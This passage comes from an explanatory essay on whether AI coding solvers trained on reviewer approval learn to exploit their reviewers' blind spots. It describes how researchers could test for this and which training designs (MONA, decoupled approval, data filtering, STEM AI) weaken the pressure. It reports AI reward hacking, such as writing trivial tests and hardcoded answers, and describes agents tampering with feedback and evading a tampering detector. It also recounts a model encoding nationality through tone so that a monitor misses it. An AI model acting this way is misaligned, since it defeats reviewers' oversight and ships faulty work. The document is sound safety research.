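If both kinds of fault became more common under both names, the solver would have learned what reviewers in general let through. That would be shaped output, and the experiment would repeat Wen's result without showing that the solver tells one reviewer from another.

If the faults changed with the reviewer's name, the solver would be using information about who was reviewing. That meets the definition of a reviewer model, but a two-line rule would be enough to produce the pattern, as with the favourite colours. The result wouldn't show whether the solver was hiding faults or had only stopped making an effort where it wasn't rewarded. Nor would it show that commercial solvers do this, since the laboratory would have made the blind spots unusually clear and given the solver names that identified them perfectly.

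A finding of no difference would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their procedure many times before it worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the tendency is absent or that the set-up was poor. The laboratory could guard against this ambiguity by also giving the groups different visible tastes, for instance by having Alder insist on a comment above every function. If the solver learned to write those comments only for Alder, that would show it could use the name, and a failure to exploit the blind spots would then be evidence that they are harder to learn than tastes. If it learned neither, the training was too weak to test anything.

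A further test would show whether the solver has learned a rule about names or a representation of what reviewers check. After training, the laboratory introduces a third group, Cedar, which has never given the solver a verdict, with a note that Cedar's review tool doesn't display how code handles time zones. If the solver starts to make more mistakes with time zones, it has connected what a reviewer can't see with what it needn't get right, and a rule about Alder and Birch couldn't explain that. The solver might instead take the note as a sign that time zones don't matter to the project, so the task should also state that the project's owner cares about them. The laboratory would need to run the same tasks on the solver as it was before acceptance training, because a language model might already behave this way.

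Many solvers write out their reasoning, which the laboratory could also read. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a way to do this in a non-technical setting, where a chat model's user claims to be one of its graders. Another model reads the private reasoning and records separately whether it mentions the grader, gives the grader as a reason to comply, or expresses suspicion of a test. For the coding solver, a remark that Alder won't see the malformed input would be much stronger evidence than a mere mention of Alder. The absence of such remarks wouldn't show that the solver ignores its reviewer, since Anthropic found that models can be aware of something without writing it down. If the solver suspected a test, the whole experiment would be weaker, because Højmark's team saw models recognise such set-ups and choose whatever they thought the testers wanted.

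### Swapping the reviewers

The laboratory could also give the same patches to a different reviewer. In the example above, if Birch reviewed the patches the solver wrote for Alder, acceptance would fall from 76% to 40%.

Swaps also work on a product already in use, where nobody has planted a blind spot or knows which ones exist. Suppose a coding agent has worked for two programmers, Ana and Ben, and each reviews some patches written for Ana and some written for Ben. The acceptance rates in this example are invented.

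| | Ana reviews | Ben reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Written for Ana | 76% | 55% |
| Written for Ben | 64% | 67% |

Ana is more lenient than Ben, accepting 70% of patches on average against 61%, so comparing the top left cell with the top right would exaggerate the effect of tailoring. The fair comparison is between patches reviewed by the programmer they were written for, which had an average acceptance rate of 71.5%, and patches reviewed by the other programmer, which averaged 59.5%. Tailoring a patch to its reviewer therefore raised acceptance by 12 points.

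That advantage might have innocent causes. Ana knows her own project and may accept patches to it more readily whoever wrote them, so the mixture should include patches from a version of the agent that never trained on acceptance. The agent may also have followed Ana's naming conventions, as a good colleague would. Acceptance rates can't show whether the agent learned Ana's preferences or the faults she misses, so the laboratory would still need hidden tests to find out whether the patches written for her contained more of those faults.

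Geva and colleagues recommended that test examples come from different workers than training examples. The equivalent test for a solver would compare how often its outputs are accepted by the reviewers who trained it and by similar reviewers who didn't. A lower rate among the new reviewers would indicate that training had fitted the solver to the first group. It wouldn't show that the solver could tell members of that group apart, because the same drop could occur if training had only shaped its outputs.

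### Looking for the reviewer inside the solver

A probe like those Chen's team used on a chat model could test whether the solver's internal activity contains information about the reviewer. In the two-group test, a positive result would show little, because the task includes the group's name and the solver's internal activity will reflect it whether or not the solver uses it. A more useful probe would look for the reviewer's blind spot, in a version of the test that gives the solver the reviewer's name but not the group's.

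Even then, a probe might score well by memorising which of the 40 names belongs to which group. Hewitt and Liang introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher trains a second probe on a control task, in which the labels are random, and subtracts its accuracy from the first probe's to get a measure called selectivity. Here, the control task would assign each reviewer permanently to one of two meaningless groups. If the probe were right 92% of the time about blind spots and 88% about the meaningless groups, its selectivity would be only 4 points, and it would probably have memorised the names. If it were right only 55% of the time about the meaningless groups, its selectivity would be 37 points. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI systems, low selectivity leaves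 it unclear whether the probe has found the property in question or something irrelevant.

Low selectivity isn't evidence that the property is absent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that identified words' parts of speech with about 94% accuracy and learned random tags for the same words with 74% accuracy. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicted the team's other evidence. The team traced the problem to an assumption behind control tasks, that a model's representations can't help a probe learn random labels. Representations that identify each word do help, because the probe can then attach any label to the word. In the same way, a solver that represented every reviewer in detail would make random groupings of reviewers easy to learn, so selectivity would be low even though the solver could tell reviewers apart.

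Testing the probe on reviewers who were not in its training data avoids this problem. The control probe can't predict random labels for unfamiliar reviewers, so it would be right about half the time. A probe for blind spots could do better only if the solver represented different people with the same blind spot in a similar way.

In a real product, reviewers aren't assigned at random. If one group handles mostly websites and the other mostly databases, a probe might be detecting the type of project instead of the reviewer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in a study of reasoning, where a step's position in the chain helped to predict whether it would be useful. The researchers shuffled the real labels among steps at the same position and trained control probes on the result. The real probes still ranked a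 useful step above a useless one more often than the controls did, by an average of 28 percentage points in one model and 26 in another. The same test for the solver would shuffle the reviewers' labels among patches from the same project. If the real probe does no better than one trained on the shuffled labels, it is detecting the project rather than the reviewer.

The laboratory should also run every probe on the solver as it was before acceptance training, because only an increase over the pretrained solver's results could be due to the verdicts.

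#### Removing what the probe finds

A probe can show that the solver holds some information, but not that it uses it. The next step is to remove the information and repeat the two-group test, much as Anthropic suppressed its model's awareness of a grader. Suppose the solver mishandles malformed input in 15% of patches for Alder and 10% of patches for Birch before the removal, and in 11% for both afterwards. If it still codes as well otherwise, the removed information was causing the difference between the two reviewers.

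This takes more data than the original test because it compares two differences. At the same standard, detecting that a five-point gap has closed takes about 1,300 tasks for each name, both before and after the removal. As a control, the laboratory should also remove an unrelated direction of the same size, since almost any interference might slightly disturb the solver's behaviour. Anthropic's control was a direction computed from two sentences about a train.

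If the solver became worse at everything, the removal took out too much to be informative. If the gap stayed the same, the solver might hold the same information elsewhere, or the probe might have found something that correlates with the reviewer's blind spot but doesn't affect the code. Neither result would rule out a model of the reviewer.

### Tasks outside the domain

A psychological model, the fourth level, has to be useful outside the solver's own task, so the laboratory could look for one by giving the solver a different task with the same reviewers. It would need blind spots with a human cause, because those that come from the review tools involve nothing about the people that could carry over to the new task. Suppose the reviewers in Alder skim the ends of long documents, and those in Birch rarely question a precise figure. In code, Alder would miss faults late in a long patch, and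 Birch would miss a wrong constant.

After training the solver on code, the laboratory asks it to write a budget proposal for each group, using material with some weak arguments and doubtful numbers. If the weak arguments tend to come last in Alder's version and the doubtful numbers are more common in Birch's, the solver has learned something about how each group reads, not just which patches they accept. The controls would be the same model before acceptance training and a solver trained with shuffled names. If the earlier model does as well when told about the groups' reading habits, the solver's general knowledge of people came from pretraining, and it learned from the verdicts only which group had which habit.

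Williams and colleagues provide the closest evidence on transfer. The harmful behaviour their chatbots learned with one type of problem consistently carried over to related problems, and often to quite different settings, but every setting was a conversation. A general habit of agreeing with people could carry over in the same way without any model of them. Transfer would be evidence of a psychological model only if it differed between reviewers in the way their habits do.

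A solver that failed this test might still have the knowledge. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often state an implanted belief when asked directly and yet not apply it in other tasks, so the laboratory should also ask the solver what Alder's reviewers tend to miss. Neither approach works for a solver that produces only formal proofs or chess moves, since it can't write a budget proposal or answer a question. Researchers would have only the internal probes for such a system, and they would have to guess how it might represent a person when it has processed nothing but moves or proofs.

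## Which training designs weaken the pressure, and is it worth weakening?

Testing whether a finished solver models its reviewers takes thousands of verdicts and may still be inconclusive. Developers could instead train solvers in ways that make them less likely to do so. Every such design has a drawback, so we first need to establish what developers lose when a solver learns to suit the people who judge it.

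### What a reviewer's approval is worth

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI system that designs a transit network for a new city. Its developers test it on data from invented cities and get sensible-looking plans with supporting arguments and measurements. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the plans more if the system had no model of people. A system that knows what people approve of can fit its plans to human judgement, which is all the developers have to check them with, so the check would no longer be independent.

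In the example of the plain and polished styles, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 87.5% to about 70%. Part of this fall has nothing to do with the audit, because the polished solver is correct only 60% of the time, compared with 70% for the plain solver. The rest comes from a weaker audit, which can be measured by how much acceptance raises the odds that an answer is correct. Reviewers accept 90% of correct plain answers and 30% of wrong ones, so acceptance multiplies the odds by 3, from 70:30 to 7:1. They accept 95% of correct polished answers and 60% of wrong ones, so acceptance multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. If it still multiplied them by 3, an accepted polished answer would be correct 82% of the time. So about 6 of the 17 points come from worse answers and about 11 from a weaker audit. Out of every 100 answers in each style, reviewers accept 9 wrong plain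 answers and 24 wrong polished ones.

A check stays useful if it isn't used in training. Suppose the developers have hidden tests that pass every correct answer and catch half of the wrong ones, regardless of style. Among polished answers that the reviewer approves and the tests pass, 83% are correct. The developers can rely on that figure only while they keep the tests out of the reward, because a solver trained on them could learn which faults they miss.

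Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary bugs. Developers may misunderstand their own design or implement it badly, and a faulty system that has a model of which mistakes people make and what they overlook could do more harm than one with no model of people. They present these concerns as reasons for caution that other considerations could outweigh.

### Telling modelling from manipulation

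By 2021, Garrabrant thought the strongest reason for avoiding human models was one the 2019 post had left out. The post described human modelling as close to manipulation, but he now thought the difficulty of telling the two apart by inspecting a system mattered most. He thought twenty years of serious effort might let researchers distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models its overseers for legitimate reasons from one that models them to manipulate them. A ban on thinking about people at all would therefore be much easier to enforce than a ban on thinking about them manipulatively.

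The same difficulty arises with a narrow solver. Suppose a probe finds that a coding agent represents the fact that one reviewer never opens the test files. The agent could use this to put a summary of the tests where the reviewer will see it, or to skimp on the tests. The representation might look identical in both cases, so the researchers would have to check the code to learn which was happening.

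Shah agreed that a system is harder to oversee when its proper work is close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about oversight. The methods he had in mind included deliberately difficult test cases, searches for internal signs of deception, and checks on what a system would have done in other circumstances. A system overseen this way would learn something about its overseers, but Shah expected the oversight to stop it from manipulating them. He thought oversight could perhaps halve the risk from advanced AI, while a plan to build AI that doesn't model people probably wouldn't work at all.

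Shah also argued that a useful system needs many bits of information about what people want, and that most proposals that seem to avoid human models promise only safety and would need human models to be useful as well. He added that developers who gave up human models would fall behind those who didn't, unless governments coordinated very strongly or one group was far ahead. Still, he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Garrabrant replied that using human models and avoiding them carry different kinds of risk, and that researchers had neglected the second approach, which he favoured.

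Both men had very capable general systems in mind. With a narrow solver, a developer can measure the loss of usefulness and the gain in reliability on the same scale. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, a solver trained on approval gets 57 correct patches and 24 faulty ones past its reviewers, as the polished style does. A solver trained only on automatic tests more often misses what the user wanted, so it gets only 45 correct patches accepted, along with 5 faulty ones. If a correct patch adds 1 unit of value and an accepted faulty patch subtracts c, the two solvers are worth 57 − 24c and 45 − 5c. The second is better when c is above about 0.63. In software that handles payments, one hidden fault could easily do more harm than a hundred good patches do good, while in a throwaway prototype it might do almost none.

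### Letting a machine give the verdict

The case for expecting human models was a chain of five steps, and each design weakens one of them.

| Design | Step that it weakens |
|---|---|
| A proof checker, tests or a simulator gives the verdict | Acceptance depends partly on the reviewer |
| Reviewers judge results only | Acceptance depends partly on the reviewer, whose opinions about method no longer count |
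| Developers hide who is reviewing and fix the criteria | The policy that wins the most acceptance depends on the reviewer |
| Reviewers approve one action at a time, or judge actions the solver didn't take | Training favours whatever makes outputs more acceptable |
| Developers filter the training data or start from scratch | A model of the reviewer is a compact way to carry information |

Automated checking does the most to weaken the pressure to model people, because a machine has no beliefs for the solver to influence. A clear explanation or a confident tone can sway a programmer but not a test. People still decide what the machine checks, however. A proof checker will accept a valid proof of a wrongly stated theorem. Tests cover the mistakes their author thought of, so if the author never tries a name with an accent, the solver can mishandle accents and still earn full reward. The solver's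 output then reflects the habits of a person who never reviewed it. A simulator reveals less about people because its errors are mostly about physics, though its builders chose which physics to leave out.

The drawback of automatic checks is that they leave out much of what people care about. Kumar and Garrabrant call explicit specifications fragile for this reason. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, which indicates how much a specification can miss in programming.

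Developers could combine the two and reward an answer only if it passes the tests and the reviewer accepts it. Whether that removes the pressure depends on how many wrong answers the tests catch. In the example of the two styles, if the tests catch a share t of wrong answers, the plain style earns 0.63 + 0.09(1 − t) on average and the polished style earns 0.57 + 0.24(1 − t). The plain style earns more only if t is above 60%. Tests that catch half of the wrong answers would shrink the polished style's advantage but not reverse it, since it would still earn 69% to the plain style's 67.5%.

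#### Which version the developers keep

The outer-loop optimisation described earlier remains even when a machine supplies every reward, because developers still decide which version to keep. Kumar and Garrabrant think this optimisation is weaker than training on human judgement because it acts less often. Choosing one of GitHub's nearly thirty candidate models conveys at most 4.9 bits of information, while users' responses to Cursor's Tab could convey up to 32 million bits in a day.

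Selection is also weaker because it can only choose among differences that already exist. Suppose that versions of a solver vary in acceptance rate for two unrelated reasons, how often they are correct and how good their mistakes look. Suppose also that each reason alone would produce a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of thirty versions would then beat the average by about 2.9 points, half of them due to appearance, and the best of a thousand would beat it by about 4.6. Training on verdicts isn't limited this way, because each update starts from the last one and goes further in whichever direction raised acceptance. In the two-style example, it gained nine points, all from appearance.

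This comparison leaves out debugging. Developers who read outputs they dislike will also change the training data, tests and instructions, and those changes can carry far more than five bits. If they do this over many versions, their blind spots will gradually shape the solver. A hidden test that they check before every release also becomes part of the selection.

### Hiding the reviewer

Another approach keeps human reviewers but removes the benefit of telling them apart. Since a solver may recognise reviewers even when their names are hidden, a company would have to assign them at random, so that nothing in the task predicts who will judge it. It could also give all reviewers the same written rubric, which would make their preferences more similar.

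Neither measure affects weaknesses that reviewers share, like those that the programs in Wen's study exploited. A rubric can even make shared weaknesses worse. For instance, if it omits the handling of large inputs, every reviewer will tend to neglect them.

Random assignment makes reviewers harder to tell apart, but it also sends patches to people who know less about the project. Suppose they accept 70% of wrong polished answers, where someone familiar with the code would accept 60%. The acceptance rate for polished answers would rise from 81% to 85%, and the share of accepted polished answers that are correct would fall from about 70% to 67%. Users would also lose adaptation that they like, such as code in their own style. Random assignment isn't possible for a product like Tab, because the person who accepts the suggestion also wrote the code around it.

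### Approval one step at a time

A coding agent that works for hours has more ways to win approval than a tool that suggests one line. It can arrange early steps so that its later work looks good. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a training method that removes the reward for such arrangements. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for its own reward and all the rewards that follow. In MONA, it earns credit only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The overseer makes that estimate without seeing what happens next.

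Farquhar's team tested this on a two-step programming task. The model, a version of Google's Gemini, first turned a written request into test cases. A second language model scored these for correctness but, by design, not for how well they covered the problem. The first model then wrote a program and was rewarded according to how many of its own tests the program passed.

Suppose the scorer gives 0.9 to both thorough and trivial tests. If the program later passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones, the total reward in ordinary training is 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, writing the tests earns 0.9 either way, so training doesn't favor trivial tests.

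The results matched this arithmetic. The ordinary model learned to write simple tests, many with the same correct answer, and then poor programs that passed them. It earned high measured reward but did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, and this pattern held across ten runs of each method. The result is harder to apply to real products because the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, so that training would have something to improve.

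MONA leaves the basic pressure of acceptance training in place. Farquhar and colleagues use Everitt's causal diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states and rewards, but the same analysis shows that it still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that fit into one step. The model could still write a program that checks for the expected test cases and returns the stored answers, and a chatbot could still flatter its user. MONA therefore does nothing about the polished style. MONA matters more for agents such as Composer, whose early choices can affect how users see the finished work.

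The drawback is that the solver learns only strategies whose value the overseer can foresee. AlphaGo, the system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played a move in their second game that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced it. They don't recommend the method for current systems and would first improve the monitoring of unintended behaviour.

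#### Judging an action the solver didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses the case in which an action changes the feedback itself. Suppose a cheerful message puts a reviewer in a good mood and raises their next score by 0.2, whatever they are judging. In ordinary training the message earns an extra 0.2, so the solver learns to send more cheerful messages.

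Decoupled approval breaks this link. In each situation, the system draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out the first, a, and asks the reviewer to judge the second, k. If the reviewer's honest score for k is δ and the effect of a on the reviewer's mood is c, the update to the policy's settings is proportional to

(δ + c) · ∇log π(k|s,θ)

The system chose k independently of the action that caused c, so the mood bonus raises the score of every possible k equally, and its effect on the update averages out to zero. The solver may still send cheerful messages, but training doesn't reward them for their effect on scores.

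Uesato's team tested the idea in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The agent's feedback was recorded as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and collected almost nothing. Two versions trained on approval of their own actions tampered in 18% and 26% of episodes, and decoupling cut these figures to 6% and 12%. An agent whose feedback was out of reach disturbed the blocks by accident in 6%. The team also trained an agent with a penalty from a detector that had learned to recognise tampering. That agent learned to shift the blocks a little at a time, often without setting off the detector, and tampered in 84% of episodes.

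These results come from two runs per agent, with a trained network as the reviewer. The proof also assumes that reviewers give accurate approval and that tampering changes every action's score equally. A misleading explanation attached to a patch breaks the second assumption, because it raises only that patch's score. Uesato and colleagues call such cases self-aggrandizing actions. Such actions are probably the most common kind of influence for a narrow solver. Decoupling would help with a solver that makes its reviewer generally lenient, but not with one that makes each faulty patch look sound.

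It is also harder for the reviewer, who has to imagine what would have happened if the agent had taken an action it never took. A programmer can run a finished patch, but would have to guess how one that the agent only proposed would behave.

### Results or process

If reviewers judge only results, their opinions about method stay out of the feedback, so a solver gets less information about people. But overseers use process feedback to control how a system reasons, and Shah said in the 2021 debate that doing without it seemed "really rough".

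Garrabrant described the conflict as a choice between two kinds of risk. A system that isn't taught how to reason has to find its own methods through a long search that resembles evolution, and its developers may not understand what it finds. A system that learns its reasoning from people is easier to understand at first, but it may become impossible to check that the system isn't also reasoning about those people. He didn't claim to know which risk was worse.

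For narrow solvers, whether the pressure is worth weakening depends partly on whether a faulty method causes failures in use. A chemical simulation that gives the right answer for a strange reason may do no harm. But if a coding agent passes every test by recognising the test inputs, its program will fail as soon as anyone uses it. A reviewer can spot this by reading how the agent solved the problem, but not from the test results alone.

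Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues suggests that process feedback can lose its value when developers use it as a reward. A model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based on the new version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always indicated the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. It described an English applicant's finances more critically than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures, and the monitor almost never penalised this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without information about nationality.

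An accident in the experiment is evidence against the idea that the monitor taught the model to hide its reasoning. In one run, the team reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, which meant the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, yet it still hid its use of nationality. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to discuss the subject. The experiment therefore shows that a process monitor can miss what a model learns in training, but not that the monitor's penalty caused the concealment.

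Developers can reduce the conflict by reading a solver's reasoning without using their findings in the reward. The reading then remains an independent audit, and reviewers' opinions affect the solver only when developers choose between versions. The drawback is that training doesn't correct bad methods as they appear.

A developer can't have the full benefit of both MONA and results feedback, because MONA depends on people judging whether a step looks wise before anyone knows how it turned out. When Farquhar's team replaced that judgement with the decision a fixed copy of the model reached from the rewritten application, the hidden signals came back, even though each step still earned only its own reward. A company that rewards an agent for edits that stay in the code is also rewarding an outcome, so the same problem could arise. Removing outcomes from the reward would prevent this, but the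 solver would then learn more from what people expect to work. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as overseers can accurately evaluate, which limits how much depends on foresight.

### Removing knowledge of people

The remaining designs limit what a solver initially knows about people. Without descriptions of people from pretraining, it would need many more verdicts to learn a model of the reviewer.

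Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training in program-generated virtual environments, since these contain much less information about people than human text and video do. AlphaZero shows that this works when a program can encode the rules and score the result. But these environments don't generate requests from people, such as a customer asking for a faster web page.

A less drastic option is filtering, in which developers remove material on an unwanted subject from the pretraining data. The best evidence that this works concerns biological weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text related to biological threats lacked the dangerous knowledge and were hard to retrain to acquire it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters still resisted acquiring it after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of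 such text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites a finding that a filtered model of this size was ten times more robust to such retraining than models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Those later safeguards often suppress an ability without removing it, so training a finished language model to ignore what it knows about its reviewers would probably be less reliable than filtering.

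Knowledge of people is much harder to filter out. *Deep Ignorance* notes that filtering hasn't given the same lasting protection against toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. The paper speculates that this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small set of documents, while broad tendencies don't depend on precise knowledge. By that account, a reviewer's habit of skipping test files might count as a precise fact, but a general sense of what impresses or reassures people would not. Almost everything people write, including names and comments in code, contains some of that general sense, so a filter strict enough to remove it would leave very little to learn from.

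Filters also miss things. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes early language models that picked up some French although their training data seemed to contain none. Unwanted passages also turn up in otherwise useful documents, so filtering whole documents can remove too much. A system can also regain missing knowledge through outside tools such as online search. A coding agent may not need to search, because the project it works on may contain years of its reviewers' comments.

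#### Training only on technical problems

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) assesses STEM AI, the most complete design of this kind. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which read a system's internal workings, to check that it never considers anything else. The check uses Garrabrant's easier distinction, since it only has to detect whether the system is thinking about people, not judge the purpose.

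Hubinger doubts that the training goal would be safe if developers could pursue it perfectly. The best possible solver of technical problems would probably develop aims that help with almost any task and conflict with people's interests. Confining the system is meant to stop it from getting that far, but a system that thinks only about permitted subjects could still create another system that doesn't. Hubinger suggests either preventing the system from searching internally for ways to achieve an objective or making sure that any such search is short-sighted. Both approaches depend on transparency tools that can reliably detect such a search and tell whether it is short-sighted.

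Shah's judgement of the approach depended on how capable the system was. He thought a system somewhat smarter than people would be less risky if it knew little about them, because deceiving people successfully requires a model of them. He was far more worried about much smarter systems. If such a system had goals, it would probably seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the people who control them. It could then learn about people quickly, without ever having been trained to act on their behalf.

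Some narrow solvers are already close to STEM AI. A theorem prover that learns from a proof checker, or a system that predicts protein shapes, loses little by having no knowledge of people. Other technical work is harder to separate from that knowledge. Designing a faster processor requires information about how existing factories and compilers work and what customers consider a good processor, and much of that information is in documents that people wrote for one another.

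Hubinger thinks purely technical systems could still bring very large benefits, such as curing major diseases. In his comparison, their main drawback is that they couldn't help make other AI systems safe, since that work requires thinking about people and what they want. They might also speed up technology in general, including the development of powerful AI, without making that AI safer.
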